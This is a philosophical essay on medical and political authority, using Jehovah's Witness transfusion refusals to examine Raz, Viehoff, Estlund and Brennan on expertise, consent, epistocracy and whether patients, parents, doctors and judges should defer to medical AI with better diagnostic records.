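Raz later made a second requirement explicit, the independence condition, which limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as a case that may not meet this condition. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but he still has no authority to tell her whom to marry.

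Suppose a Witness is bleeding, her hemoglobin has fallen to 4, and her surgeon tells her to accept red cells. On Raz's theory, she has to obey only if both of these statements are true:

1. *She would act better on her reasons by obeying.* If survival were all that mattered, she clearly would. But if God forbids red cells, that is a reason too, and the surgeon is no better than she is at judging it.
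2. *Here it is more important to decide correctly than to decide for herself.* This is very doubtful, because the choice concerns her own body and what she thinks she owes God.

The case is different for a patient who refuses only because she thinks transfusions kill more people than severe anemia does. She would do much better by obeying the surgeon, so the first statement is true of her. Only the independence condition can explain why the surgeon still has no authority over her.

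Raz's theory therefore relies heavily on that condition, but the condition leaves open which matters people should decide for themselves. Someone who thinks staying alive is more important than making one's own choices could accept the whole theory and conclude that patients must obey their surgeons. Avoiding that conclusion requires a separate argument that people should control what happens to their own bodies.

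Both statements are easier to defend when a mother refuses blood for her son. Her reasons include his interest in staying alive, which she would serve better by following the doctor's advice. Deciding for herself also matters less, because the treatment is for him. Her interest in raising him her own way hardly extends to a choice that will probably kill him.

So Raz's theory supports treating the mother and her child differently, but courts couldn't simply apply it. The theory is about the reasons people actually have, whatever they believe, so a judge who used it to overrule Rhoda Labrenz would have had to decide whether her religion was true.

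### Who can recognize the expert?

Viehoff starts from Raz's idea that authority is a service to the people who obey it. He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One is that others must obey a person *because* she is an expert. The other is that experts should hold offices, such as seats in a government or on a court, whose authority has some other basis.

He accepts that people sometimes have a duty to obey an expert. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell another passenger what to do. She has a duty to try to save the sick man, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do it, so she should do what he says because he says it. But the orders are conditional. They bind her only because she already has good reason to save the man, and the doctor need not be an expert on whether she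 has that reason.

Viehoff adds that the person who obeys must be able to recognize the expert. Suppose a patient answers 60 percent of yes-or-no medical questions correctly by herself, while real experts get 90 percent right and impostors 30 percent. If she picks a real expert with probability *p* and follows the advice, her chance of being right is

0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*.

If she picks a real expert 80 percent of the time, obeying the person she picks will make her right 78 percent of the time, which is better than deciding for herself. If she picks a real expert only 40 percent of the time, obeying will make her right 54 percent of the time, and she should trust her own judgment.

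Viehoff goes slightly too far in saying that people must be more reliable at recognizing the expert than at answering the questions themselves. In this example she gains if she picks a real expert more than half the time, because even impostors are sometimes right. If impostors were always wrong, she would have to pick a real expert more than two-thirds of the time.

Patients can usually recognize medical experts, because they can find out where a doctor trained and how often patients have sued her. It is much harder to recognize someone who knows whether a person should risk death for her faith. As Viehoff points out, we can tell whether a shoemaker is good without being able to make shoes, because we can feel whether the shoes fit. But we can judge someone's moral record only by using our own moral views, so a devout Witness and an atheist will disagree about whether the Governing Body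 is wise.

This supports the adult's right to refuse. The surgeon is a recognizable expert on how to keep her alive, but she would have to follow his instructions only if she already had a duty to stay alive by accepting blood. She denies having that duty, and his medical training doesn't qualify him to correct her.

A parent's position is closer to that of the passenger on the plane:

1. A parent has a duty to try to save her child's life.
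2. The doctor knows best how to save it, and she can recognize that he does.
3. So she should follow his instructions.

This is the best argument that a parent must obey a doctor, and for most parents it is sound. A Witness mother will answer that her duty to save her son doesn't extend to breaking God's law. She may be wrong, but the doctor's medical expertise can't prove that she is, so someone else has to settle the dispute.

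She can't settle it by appealing to her authority as a parent, either. Viehoff suggests that parental authority rests on expertise, since parents usually know better than a small child what he should do. The child benefits from obeying them even though he doesn't know why. But he also can't tell when their judgment is no longer good for him, so somebody else has to watch for that. Viehoff notes that state institutions supervise parents to some extent.

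Everyone involved needs to have the same supervisor. If the mother's expert were a church elder and the father's a hematologist, each parent would have to obey a different person about the same child. Viehoff makes this objection to rule by moral experts in general, arguing that people in a society with many moral views will recognize different experts, so no single expert will have authority over them all.

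A judge avoids this problem because his authority comes from his office. When Gerard Hogan held his hearing in the middle of the night, there were surely doctors in Dublin who knew far more about anemia, and perhaps wiser judges too, but knowing more didn't entitle any of them to authorize the transfusion. Governments have good reason to appoint able judges, and Viehoff agrees that expertise should count in filling offices, but he denies that it gives anyone a right to one. The child benefits from an able judge even if his parents can't recognize the judge's ability.

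### Can a wrongful refusal count as consent?

Most people never agreed to obey a government, so Estlund needs his own explanation of why anyone has to. He proposed one in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). Everyone accepts that consent sometimes has no effect, for example when a robber obtains it at gunpoint. Estlund argues that refusing to consent can also have no effect. In some cases, a person who wrongly refuses to accept someone's authority comes under it anyway, as if she had agreed. He calls this normative consent.

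In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If her authority depended on his actual consent, he could escape it by behaving badly, and Estlund finds that hard to believe. Estlund also thinks Joe has to obey some mistaken orders. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure the fresh water first, he should normally still get the bandages.

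According to Estlund, if Joe's refusal would have made no difference, he can't escape the duty merely because nobody asked him to agree.

This idea looks dangerous for patients. Suppose a widow with a small baby and no relatives refuses red cells and is morally wrong to do so. A doctor might argue that her refusal therefore has no effect and that he may transfuse her as if she had agreed.

Estlund's own view rules out this argument. He holds that a refusal to be touched is binding even when it is wrong. A husband or wife may be wrong to refuse sex too often, but the refusal still forbids it. The same is true of some property. If a friend has lent you his car several times, you may be wrong not to lend him yours for an evening, but he still may not take it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund likewise said normative consent was plausible for authority, as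 opposed to "coercion or other invasive actions".

Authority only creates duties, so normative consent could at most give the widow a duty to say yes when her doctor tells her to. That duty wouldn't permit him to treat her if she still said no. A Witness who isn't wrong to refuse in the first place doesn't even have that duty.

Estlund admits he has no general rule for when a wrongful refusal loses its force. He thinks a refusal can lose its force outside questions of authority, as when someone never lets a roommate play the stereo. So his treatment of the body looks more like a firm intuition than a consequence of his theory. But the intuition is widely shared, and the Pennsylvania judge who refused to make a man donate marrow to his dying cousin acted on it.

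When a parent refuses for a child, the doctors would be touching the child's body, not the parent's, so Estlund's protection of people's control over their own bodies doesn't directly apply. Even so, doctors shouldn't treat a parent's wrongful refusal as having no effect and go ahead as if she had consented, because any doctor who considered a refusal wrong could then ignore it without asking anyone. Doctors and parents disagree about whether the refusal is wrong, so neither should have the final say.

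A better use of Estlund's idea is to ask whether parents would be wrong to reject the authority of the courts. He argues this way about juries, and his reasoning carries over to children:

1. Some children will die unless somebody can settle disputes between their parents and their doctors.
2. A court that hears both sides settles them more reliably than chance, and people of different religions can accept that it does.
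3. So it would be wrong for a parent to refuse to accept the court's authority over such disputes.
4. So the court has that authority over her, whether or not she ever agreed to it.

Critics doubt that an urgent need creates a duty to accept authority. Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, argues that Joe only has a duty to help the injured efficiently. That will often mean following the flight attendant's lead, but he doesn't have to put himself under her authority. Hall adds that the urgent task gives Joe a reason to follow only the orders that help to complete it. Real authority should be able to create duties that people didn't already have.

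Estlund could reply that Joe should follow the order to fetch bandages even though fetching them isn't the best way to help. Hall's view can also explain this. Arguing in a wrecked plane wastes time, so following a slightly mistaken order may still be the most efficient way to help.

A related objection is that the consent Estlund imagines is unnecessary. If a child's need for protection makes it wrong to reject the court's authority, perhaps the need creates that authority directly. Estlund answers that whether someone should agree to an authority and whether that authority already exists are separate questions. It might be very rude for a passenger to refuse to follow your rules about looking after your car, even if you have no authority over her yet. The rudeness explains why she should agree, and the fact that she should agree explains your authority.

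The reply shows that his theory isn't circular, but it doesn't show that the extra step is necessary. Who is right makes little difference to the parent, because even if Hall is right, she still has to let the court's decision stand when that is the best way to protect children in her son's position.

### What an overruled parent owes

Suppose a court authorizes a red cell transfusion for a four-year-old over his mother's objection. She has good reason to believe the doctors about his chances, just as she would if she were the patient. *Doctor Knows Best* (2021) defends such trust in doctors' knowledge while giving patients' values a separate role in the decision. But the court's order applies whether or not she believes the doctors.

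Estlund uses juries to explain how an order can bind someone who thinks it is wrong. After a properly conducted trial, a jailer who is convinced that a prisoner is innocent may not free him, and a victim who is sure that an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him privately. Both can still think the jury made a mistake, but they have to respect the verdict because the trial let each side present evidence and question the other's. If juries decided by tossing a coin, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect their verdicts.

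The mother doesn't have to obey the doctors either. They are usually a party to the case, and even after winning they can't require her to sign a consent form. The parents in Scotland who had to bring their daughter to the hospital for tetanus injections were obeying Lord Braid, not her doctor.

The mother has to accept that an impartial court has the right to decide, so she may not take her son out of the hospital or stop the nurse from starting the transfusion. She may still appeal, suggest alternatives, and tell anyone that the judge was wrong.

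There are good reasons to let a court decide instead of doctors or parents. Doctors spent decades transfusing patients who didn't benefit, so somebody should test their claims. Parents may be prepared to lose a child for a belief the child has never adopted. A judge can be wrong too, but usually has no stake in the case. A Witness mother also has her own reason to accept this, since courts have protected the right of Witnesses like Malette to refuse blood for themselves.

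Her duty to respect the decision is weaker if the hearing was a formality. In Rosa Pindo Mulla's case, the duty judge in Madrid relied on an inaccurate fax. If a judge decided a child's case that way, the parents would have little reason to respect the order. The doctors might still be right to transfuse the child, because he would need blood to survive however badly the judge behaved. The parents could fairly complain about how the judge decided, but they still shouldn't stop the nurse.

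Estlund says that mistaken verdicts bind people only within limits, but he doesn't say exactly where those limits are. A mother who thinks a transfusion will deprive her son of eternal life will naturally think a court order for one falls far outside them. But if each parent's beliefs set the limits, court orders would bind only the parents who agreed with them. The limits have to depend on what people outside her religion could also recognize as outrageous, such as an order to baptize her son into another church.

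When there is no time to reach a judge, the doctor decides, but only because the law allows it in an emergency. The mother can ask a court afterwards whether it really was an emergency.

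## Does the exception for children support giving more political power to the more competent?

Adults may make medical decisions for a four-year-old, partly because he can't judge what he needs, though knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to overrule a competent patient. So better judgment seems to matter once the other person's judgment is poor enough. Many adults know very little about politics, and their votes help decide what the law makes everyone else do. Perhaps their poor judgment is a reason to give them less say in elections, just as a child's is a reason to overrule him about medicine.

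Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a conference draft, works through this argument. Epistocracy is his word for political rule, or extra political power, for those who know more. He opposes it, and he named the expert/boss fallacy, but he thinks democrats need a clearer and stronger answer than they have given so far. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have a right to make their own choices, even when someone else would choose better.
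2. That right gives way when the competence gap is large enough, as it is with small children.
3. People also have a right to an equal vote, even when others would vote better.
4. Votes affect other people, so the right to an equal vote should be no harder to override than the right to make one's own choices.
5. So the right to an equal vote should also give way when the competence gap is large enough.

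Someone who wants epistocracy has to add a sixth step, that many adult voters are on the wrong side of such a gap.

### What a competence gap is

Estlund uses "paternalism" broadly, for any interference meant to prevent a person's mistakes, whether they would hurt him or wrong somebody else. Usually, preventing a mistake isn't a good enough reason to interfere. It sometimes is when both of these conditions hold:

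- The person's competence at this kind of decision is below a certain threshold.
- Someone else could prevent sufficiently serious mistakes by interfering.

The name "competence gap" is slightly misleading, as he admits, because a difference in competence isn't enough to create one. Suppose we could score people from 0 to 100 on how well they make a certain kind of decision, that the threshold is 60, and that an improvement of ten points is large enough to matter. If a man scores 50 and his sister would score 65 on his behalf, there is a competence gap. If he scores 70 and she would score 99, there is no gap, although the difference between them is almost twice as large. He is already above the threshold, so her greater competence doesn't justify letting her decide for him.

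An adult patient may know far less about blood loss than her surgeon, but she understands her decision well enough to make it. Somebody has to decide for a four-year-old because he doesn't understand enough to decide for himself. But courts have also overruled capable teenagers, so competence can't be the whole basis of the exception for children.

Competence also doesn't explain why courts overrule parents. The judge could order a blood transfusion for Cheryl Labrenz without anyone showing that her mother, Rhoda, was an incompetent adult. Rhoda lost because her refusal endangered Cheryl's life rather than her own. This matters for the political argument because a voter's choice also affects other people, so a voter may be more like a parent than a patient.

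### Equal votes and power over other people

Defenders of democracy often say that people have a right to govern themselves and do so through equal votes. Estlund doesn't think this is accurate, because a woman who votes against a tax and loses is governed by her neighbors, not herself, when she pays it.

Equal votes can provide symmetrical subjection, which means that nobody has legal power over another person that the other person lacks over them. Suppose Ana and Ben live in a town that votes on its speed limits. Each has one vote and the police can fine either of them, so each is subject to the other's power to the same degree. If the town gives Ben a second vote because he is a traffic engineer, he has more power over Ana than she has over him, even though he still has to obey the speed limit. This asymmetrical subjection can also exist when votes are equal, if some voters don't have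 to obey the laws they help to make.

Estlund contrasts speed limits with street names. If Ben had two votes on street names, he would have more influence on the result, but arguably no more power over Ana, because nobody would be forcing her to do anything.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau offered a way to deny that citizens are subject to each other. He argued that a properly conducted majority vote discovers the "general will", which is part of every citizen's own will, so people who obey the result obey only themselves. Estlund replies that an oracle or a wise elite might discover the general will too. So even if Rousseau was right about freedom, it does not depend on equal votes.

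Estlund therefore suggests that the right to an equal vote is a right against asymmetrical subjection, a hypothesis he finds plausible but doesn't claim to have proved. Whatever its basis, the right has limits, because children have to obey the law and can't vote. Every democracy requires some competence of its voters. Estlund defines epistocracy as a system with an "unconventionally high competence threshold for the right to vote", and asks what justifies the usual threshold but not a significantly higher one.

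He also concedes that a voter's claim to political power is much weaker than a patient's claim to be left alone. A patient who refuses red cells is mainly deciding what happens to her own body, while a voter is helping to decide what the government will force other people to do.

### Are people owed competent voters?

The philosopher Jason Brennan starts from this concession. Brennan (2011) argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that nobody should have to live under the decisions of incompetent voters, just as nobody should have to be operated on by an incompetent surgeon. He describes three juries that convict a defendant. The first ignored the evidence, the second relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the man because he was a Muslim. In each case the government would wrong the defendant by punishing him, even if he were guilty.

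Brennan draws a general rule from these cases, the competence principle. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if the people who made the decision were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made it in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Governments do all these things, and voters choose governments. Brennan concludes that universal suffrage is unjust and proposes requiring people to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before voting. He would let a three-year-old prodigy vote if she passed.

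This argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy because Brennan claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be in charge, not that experts should be in charge because they are experts. But excluding incompetent people does harm of the same kind. Munn, in *Against Democracy Epistocracy*, points out that people who fail the exam would lose control over their own lives, liberty and property to a government they had no part in choosing. Brennan could answer that being badly governed is worse than being left out of the choice. That may be true in some countries, but the case for the exam would then depend on how much better the government would be, and he concedes that nobody knows. He suggests trying the exam first in one American state, perhaps New Hampshire.

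### Where is the threshold?

The simplest reply is that nearly all adults are above the threshold, so they keep their right to an equal vote even if other people would vote much better. Munn notes that democracies that test voters' capacity generally ask only whether voters understand the nature and significance of voting and can choose between the options. Few adults would fail this test, which is much like the one for medical capacity.

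Brennan thinks that standard is far too low, and the medical comparison partly supports him. The law can accept a low standard for refusing blood because the patient's own body is at stake. We ask much more of people whose mistakes could kill others, such as pilots. So a woman's competence to refuse a transfusion doesn't show that she is competent to help choose a government.

A better defense of the low standard draws on *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, which argues that voters can easily be competent enough if political parties are sound. Competence to vote, like medical capacity, depends on the decision. If every candidate would govern tolerably well, voters need little skill to make an acceptable choice. But this defense is weakest when a dangerous party has a real chance of winning.

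Another defense is that a crowd can be much more reliable than its members. In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan illustrates this with a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter independently has a 52 percent chance of getting it right. With more than 2,633 voters, the majority is more reliable than a single ruler who is right 98 percent of the time.

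The same mathematics can count against democracy. If each voter has only a 48 percent chance of being right, a majority of 2,633 voters will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Real voters also copy each other and watch the same news, so their mistakes aren't independent. The theorem shows only that poorly informed individuals can make up a competent electorate.

Brennan cites research in which voters made systematic mistakes about economics. Munn answers that a competent voter may reasonably accept some economic cost for the sake of social justice or the climate. This is a good reply when people disagree about goals, but it doesn't apply to a voter who supports a tariff because she wrongly believes it will lower prices.

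The claim that many adults fall below the threshold remains unproven, partly because Brennan doesn't say exactly where the threshold is. He thinks it is enough to rely on uncontroversial ideas about competence, but these support excluding very few people, while his exam would probably exclude millions.

### Overruling a parent and taking away a vote

If voters resemble parents, we should look at how courts treat parents. A judge, who is bound by law and relies on evidence about one child, takes one decision away from the parents and leaves them almost all the others.

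Parents don't have to pass a biology exam to make medical decisions for their children. Such an exam would also be a poor way to identify parents who would refuse a transfusion, because many Witness parents who refuse blood understand the danger, and many parents who know little biology agree to a transfusion as soon as a doctor recommends it.

The closest political equivalent to overruling a parent is a constitutional court that strikes down a law because it seriously harms somebody. The court blocks one bad decision and leaves everyone with an equal vote. Brennan mentions something similar, putting many matters in a constitution so that majorities can't decide them, but he doesn't compare it with his exam. People who model their politics on the exception for children should prefer the court to the exam.

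Brennan can fairly answer that it is sometimes right to test people before they make a bad decision. Surgeons need medical degrees before they operate, because it would be absurd to let anyone operate until a patient died. But his own principle requires each decision to be made competently, and, as Munn observes, passing an exam shows only that people could vote well, not that they do. A well-informed voter may still choose a candidate out of spite. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, likewise objects that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness.

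Who runs the test also matters. A judge in a transfusion case normally gains nothing from deciding either way, but a government that writes a voter exam may win the next election by slanting the questions in its favor. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress banned the tests in 1965. Brennan accepts that a ruling party might abuse an exam, and that badly run exams could produce worse government than universal suffrage.

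### Laws that bind everyone alike

For their own good, many democracies already limit what competent adults may do. In *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy*, Brennan and Freiman argue that anyone who supports such limits must also support limits on voting. Some people defend soda taxes, cigarette bans and compulsory retirement saving because people make predictable mistakes about their own interests. Brennan and Freiman say the same reasoning supports restricting how people vote, and may support it even more strongly.

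Estlund's distinction offers a reply. Unequal votes put some citizens under the power of others. A soda tax passed by a democratic legislature limits everyone's choices but doesn't do this, because it applies to those who voted for it as well as those who voted against it, and all of them had an equal vote. Illinois's law on child neglect, which the Labrenz judges applied, also bound every parent in the state, whatever their religion.

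Estlund concludes only that, although paternalistic laws are sometimes justified, it doesn't follow that asymmetrical subjection ever is, because these laws can leave subjection symmetrical. The right against asymmetrical subjection may be harder to override than the right against paternalism, but someone still has to show that it is.

Childhood itself is a harder example for democrats, because children are subject to people they have no legal power over. But childhood is temporary. Everyone who can't vote at ten can vote at 18 if they live that long, so the rule treats people equally over a whole life. Estlund worried in *Democratic Authority* that unequal votes would put some citizens permanently under the rule of others. Brennan replies that almost anyone could pass his exam with enough effort. That may be true, but a woman who works two jobs and never passes would live her whole life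 under laws she had no say in.

### Who counts as competent?

Estlund's main objection to epistocracy is that reasonable people will disagree about who is competent. He calls a view "qualified" if it is reasonable enough to count, even if mistaken. Under his acceptability requirement, nobody may hold political power on grounds that conflict with a qualified view.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund tests this requirement on John Stuart Mill's moderate proposal to give every adult a vote and educated people more than one. Estlund accepts that education helps people vote wisely. But it doesn't follow that the educated *as a group* would vote more wisely, because they may also share some trait that does more harm than their education does good. For instance, they might be richer than other people and know little about poverty.

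A supporter of Mill could correct for this by choosing a group of educated people with the same mix of classes, races and sexes as the whole population. Estlund answers that the group might still include too many racists, which would be hard to test for, or share a flaw nobody had thought of. In his example, the highly educated turn out to be more sexually frustrated than other people and vote for puritanical laws. He thinks a reasonable person could suspect such a flaw without being able to name it, and that this suspicion is enough to rule out the extra votes.

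Political competence is much easier to dispute than a doctor's knowledge of blood loss, which most Witnesses accept. Even Brennan imagines an election between a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties and one who would do the opposite. A reasonable voter might think knowing economics hardly matters for that choice.

Brennan objects that the acceptability requirement would also rule out voting ages, since reasonable people disagree about whether the limit should be 16 or 18. *Against a Minimum Voting Age* (Cook 2013) also argues that a minimum age relies on an unreasonably controversial view of competence, and would replace it with a procedural test. Estlund admitted in a footnote that excluding children from voting poses an important challenge to his argument. He could reply that no reasonable person thinks four-year-olds should vote, so some limit is acceptable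 even if its exact position isn't. That seems right, but a supporter of exams could say the same about people who know nothing about an election.

Mulligan argues that if a vague suspicion about the educated is enough for the requirement to rule out epistocracy, a vague suspicion about ordinary voters should be enough to rule out democracy. People could reasonably believe that voters' prejudices cancel out the advantage of large numbers, and the evidence for that is better than the evidence for Estlund's unnamed flaw. He says that an objection that would defeat every plausible form of government can't be sound unless we are prepared to be anarchists.

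Mulligan is right that a flaw nobody can describe or look for shouldn't decide how a country is governed. His comparison is less convincing. The case for equal votes doesn't depend on some citizens being wiser than others, so doubts about who is wise don't undermine it in the same way. But it does depend on the electorate governing at least tolerably well, which reasonable people can also doubt.

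Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen worries that some form of epistocracy might meet the requirement. Suppose a country picked 10,000 adults at random, gave them a year's course on the main political issues, and let only them vote. Estlund objected to Mill that education goes together with other traits, such as wealth. Random selection breaks that connection, as it does in a medical trial, so the only new bias to worry about would come from the course. Reasonable people might distrust whoever designed the course, but they would have much less to object to than under Mill's plan. If this system is still worse than equal votes for everyone, the main reason must be something other than doubt about who is competent, perhaps that the other citizens would be subject to the 10,000 without having the same power over them.

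There is also a dispute about whether political knowledge makes people better judges. Another critique of Brennan, also called *Against Epistocracy*, points to a strong link between political knowledge and dogmatism, and to frequent disagreement among social scientists. Gibbons (2022) replies that the psychological evidence is more complicated, and that well-designed institutions could avoid giving power to dogmatic people.

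### How much better would the government have to be?

The analogy with children shows that a right against being ruled by others can have limits based on competence. It also shows that voters can't defend their power as patients defend their refusals, because a vote is partly power over someone else. But it doesn't show that ordinary adults fall below the relevant threshold of competence. The way courts treat parents is also a poor model for unequal votes, because a parent who is overruled on one decision keeps her general power to decide.

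None of this makes equal votes an absolute right. Suppose a country's voters kept choosing governments that caused famines, and a fair exam accepted by people of every party would reliably prevent them. It would be hard to tell the starving that equal votes mattered more. Estlund raises this problem for every defense of democracy based on equality, including his own. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that democracy matters because it avoids a social hierarchy, but how much injustice should we accept to avoid one? Estlund's own defense requires the grounds for power to be acceptable to every qualified view, but why is that worth more than better laws, when many of those views are mistaken?

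Estlund says democrats must answer the challenge, but he doesn't present it as a refutation of democracy. He sees two ways to answer it, which democrats can combine. They can argue that political equality matters more than the improvement epistocracy would bring, or that democracy makes good enough decisions that the improvement would be small. He doubts that an appeal to equality will succeed without some evidence that democracies decide reasonably well.

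## Would anyone have to defer to an AI whose judgment was clearly better?

Reasonable people can agree more easily about who is better at finding tumors than about which voters are wise, because doctors eventually learn which patients had tumors. In several tests, AI systems have found tumors more accurately than doctors. If the systems keep improving, patients, parents and judges will have to decide how far to defer to an AI whose medical judgment is clearly better than any person's.

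### Where AI already does better

The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal practice. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Screening caught 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other. In both groups, 1.5 percent of women without cancer had a false alarm.

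The trial compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't, so it can't show how well the software would do alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software by itself on 115,973 mammograms from British screening services. The software found 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first person to read each scan. For every thousand women without cancer, it wrongly flagged about nine more than the first reader did. When 12 sites ran the software on new patients, the scans differed enough from the old ones that its cutoff needed adjusting.

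AI also does well at diagnosing difficult illnesses. Microsoft's diagnostic system, which imitates a panel of specialists, solved 83 percent of complex cases in a simulation (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). General physicians would normally refer such patients to a specialist, so the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage.

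Other results are less impressive. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested AI models on real chest-pain cases from emergency departments and found that their wrong diagnoses tended to rest on a single test result. When the models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of three available measurements of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Emergency doctors start from the patient's history and watch how the results change. Doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, according to The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026).

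The screening and diagnosis studies scored answers that someone could check, such as whether a woman had cancer. None scored an AI on whether a patient should risk death to keep a religious command, and it is hard to see where the correct answers for such a test would come from.

Suppose, though, that hospitals had an AI that was far better than any doctor at predicting which patients would die without a transfusion of red cells, and that years of published results proved it.

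### An adult who refuses

A competent Witness has a hemoglobin of 5. The AI estimates her risk of death at 30 percent without red cells and 2 percent with them, and it recommends a transfusion, which she refuses.

An adult patient should believe the AI's estimate, since its published record makes its expertise easier to recognize than most surgeons'. But she has no duty to obey it, and nobody may use its advice to overrule her. David Shulman had to pay Georgette Malette damages even though he had treated her competently, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't have helped him.

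The AI's recommendation also depends on a value judgment. IBM's Watson for Oncology, an early system that advised on cancer treatment, ranked the options by how long patients survived without disease. Some patients would rather have a shorter life with fewer side effects. An AI that ranks treatments by survival alone will rank a transfusion first for this Witness, even though she has ruled it out. If its designers let her enter her own priorities, it could look for the safest treatment without donated red cells.

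Her doctor is in a different position. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors should normally align their medical verdicts with those of an AI that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are, but accept that a patient's values can be a reason to choose a different treatment. So the doctor may have to accept the AI's estimate of the Witness's chances while helping her go against its recommendation.

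Bjerring and Busch worry more about explanation. They imagine an AI that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The patient, Mary, would much prefer hormone treatment, but nobody can tell her why the AI gives it such a low chance of success. Bjerring and Busch conclude that she can't make a properly informed choice. She does lose something important, because an explanation might have shown her that the estimate didn't fit her case. But a refusal of blood can be valid without that kind of explanation. A patient can understand that she may die, as the *Pindo Mulla* judges required, without knowing how anyone calculated the risk.

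It would be more troubling if the AI were certain that the patient would later regret refusing blood. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) explains that, on the standard view, adults have a "right to be wrong", so doctors must respect a competent refusal even if they know the patient will regret it. Some philosophers disagree. Her doctor should probably offer to tell her about the prediction, since she might want to take it into account, but she would still be free to refuse blood.

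### Parents who refuse for their child

The case for a duty to defer is much stronger when people decide for someone else. Bjerring and Busch wrote about doctors, but their reasoning extends naturally to parents:

1. Parents have power over their child's treatment for the child's benefit.
2. So they should use the most reliable way they can find of telling what will benefit him.
3. The AI is more reliable than they are about which treatment will keep him alive, and its record lets them see that it is.
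4. They can't reply that they are deciding about their own bodies.
5. So they should follow its advice, even if they don't understand how it reached it.

Suppose the AI picks the better treatment for 97 of every 100 seriously ill children, while parents relying on their own judgment pick it for 70. If the parents insist on deciding for themselves, 27 more children in every 100 will get the worse treatment, and any who die as a result will have gained nothing from their parents' independent thinking.

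The same argument applies to doctors and judges. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to override them, which protects patients when the software is wrong. But people can also be wrong to override it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites a crash on a British rollercoaster that seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerized safety system. A doctor who ignores a better AI on a hunch risks her patient's life rather than her own.

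Most parents should defer to an AI whose judgment is clearly better than theirs, because they want their son to live and disagree with it only about how to save him. But an AI's advice can't settle a religious objection any more than a doctor's can, so a Witness mother's case would still go to court. She would have to accept the judge's decision because the judge, unlike the AI, has the power to overrule her.

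Even when parents are wrong about the medicine, it doesn't follow that a court should always enforce the AI's advice. A very good AI could probably improve slightly on almost every choice parents make, and a literal reading of the best interests standard would let a court override them each time. The better the AI's advice, the more families need a harm threshold to protect them from that reading.

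The AI could still change which cases reach the threshold. Doctors may know only that 1 in 100 children bleeds badly during a certain operation. If the AI showed that one boy's risk was 1 in 5, a judge would have a much stronger reason to authorize blood in advance. If it showed that his risk was 1 in 100,000, his parents might avoid going to court.

Someone might instead ask the AI what the boy will think when he grows up. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that predicted future preferences can help to show what is best for a child, but that they can't stand in for his decision in the way an unconscious adult's earlier values can. The treatment may change what he later wants. The evidence will also be biased, because only children who survive can give an opinion. If the AI predicted that a four-year-old would become a devout Witness and wish he had never received blood, the transfusion would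 still have allowed him to grow up and hold that belief.

Such predictions might be more useful to teenagers. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a 16-year-old Witness with sickle cell disease who refuses blood. She might think again if she learned that she would probably change her mind. They also discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant and later accepted one. At 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind, but they suggest that she may have been able to change it partly because nobody had forced her. If an AI had correctly predicted her later view, a judge might have relied on the prediction to order the transplant, and she might then have resented it.

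### When the AI and the doctors disagree

Pozzi and colleagues examine three rules for disagreements between an AI and a doctor: follow the AI, let the doctor overrule it, or ask a second doctor. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, who has heard how much the patient fears another bleed, would rather monitor the clot.

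They argue that none of the three rules works in every case, because the AI and the doctor rely on different information. The AI can compare the patient with many similar ones, while the doctor has talked to this patient. Each may be partly right. The doctor might reconsider and choose a short course of the drug, which carries less risk of bleeding.

They are writing about doctors at work, but a judge could face the same problem. Suppose doctors think a boy needs red cells and the AI predicts that he will recover without them. His Witness parents naturally cite the AI. In similar cases the AI has been right 90 percent of the time and the doctors 80 percent, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 such cases:

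- both are right in 720;
- only the AI is right in 180;
- only the doctors are right in 80;
- both are wrong in 20.

They disagree in 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of those, or 69 percent. So the judge should believe the AI is probably right that the boy won't need blood. But there is a 31 percent chance that he will, three times the AI's overall error rate. An unnecessary transfusion would do him far less harm than a necessary one that came too late, so the judge should let the doctors transfuse him if he gets worse.

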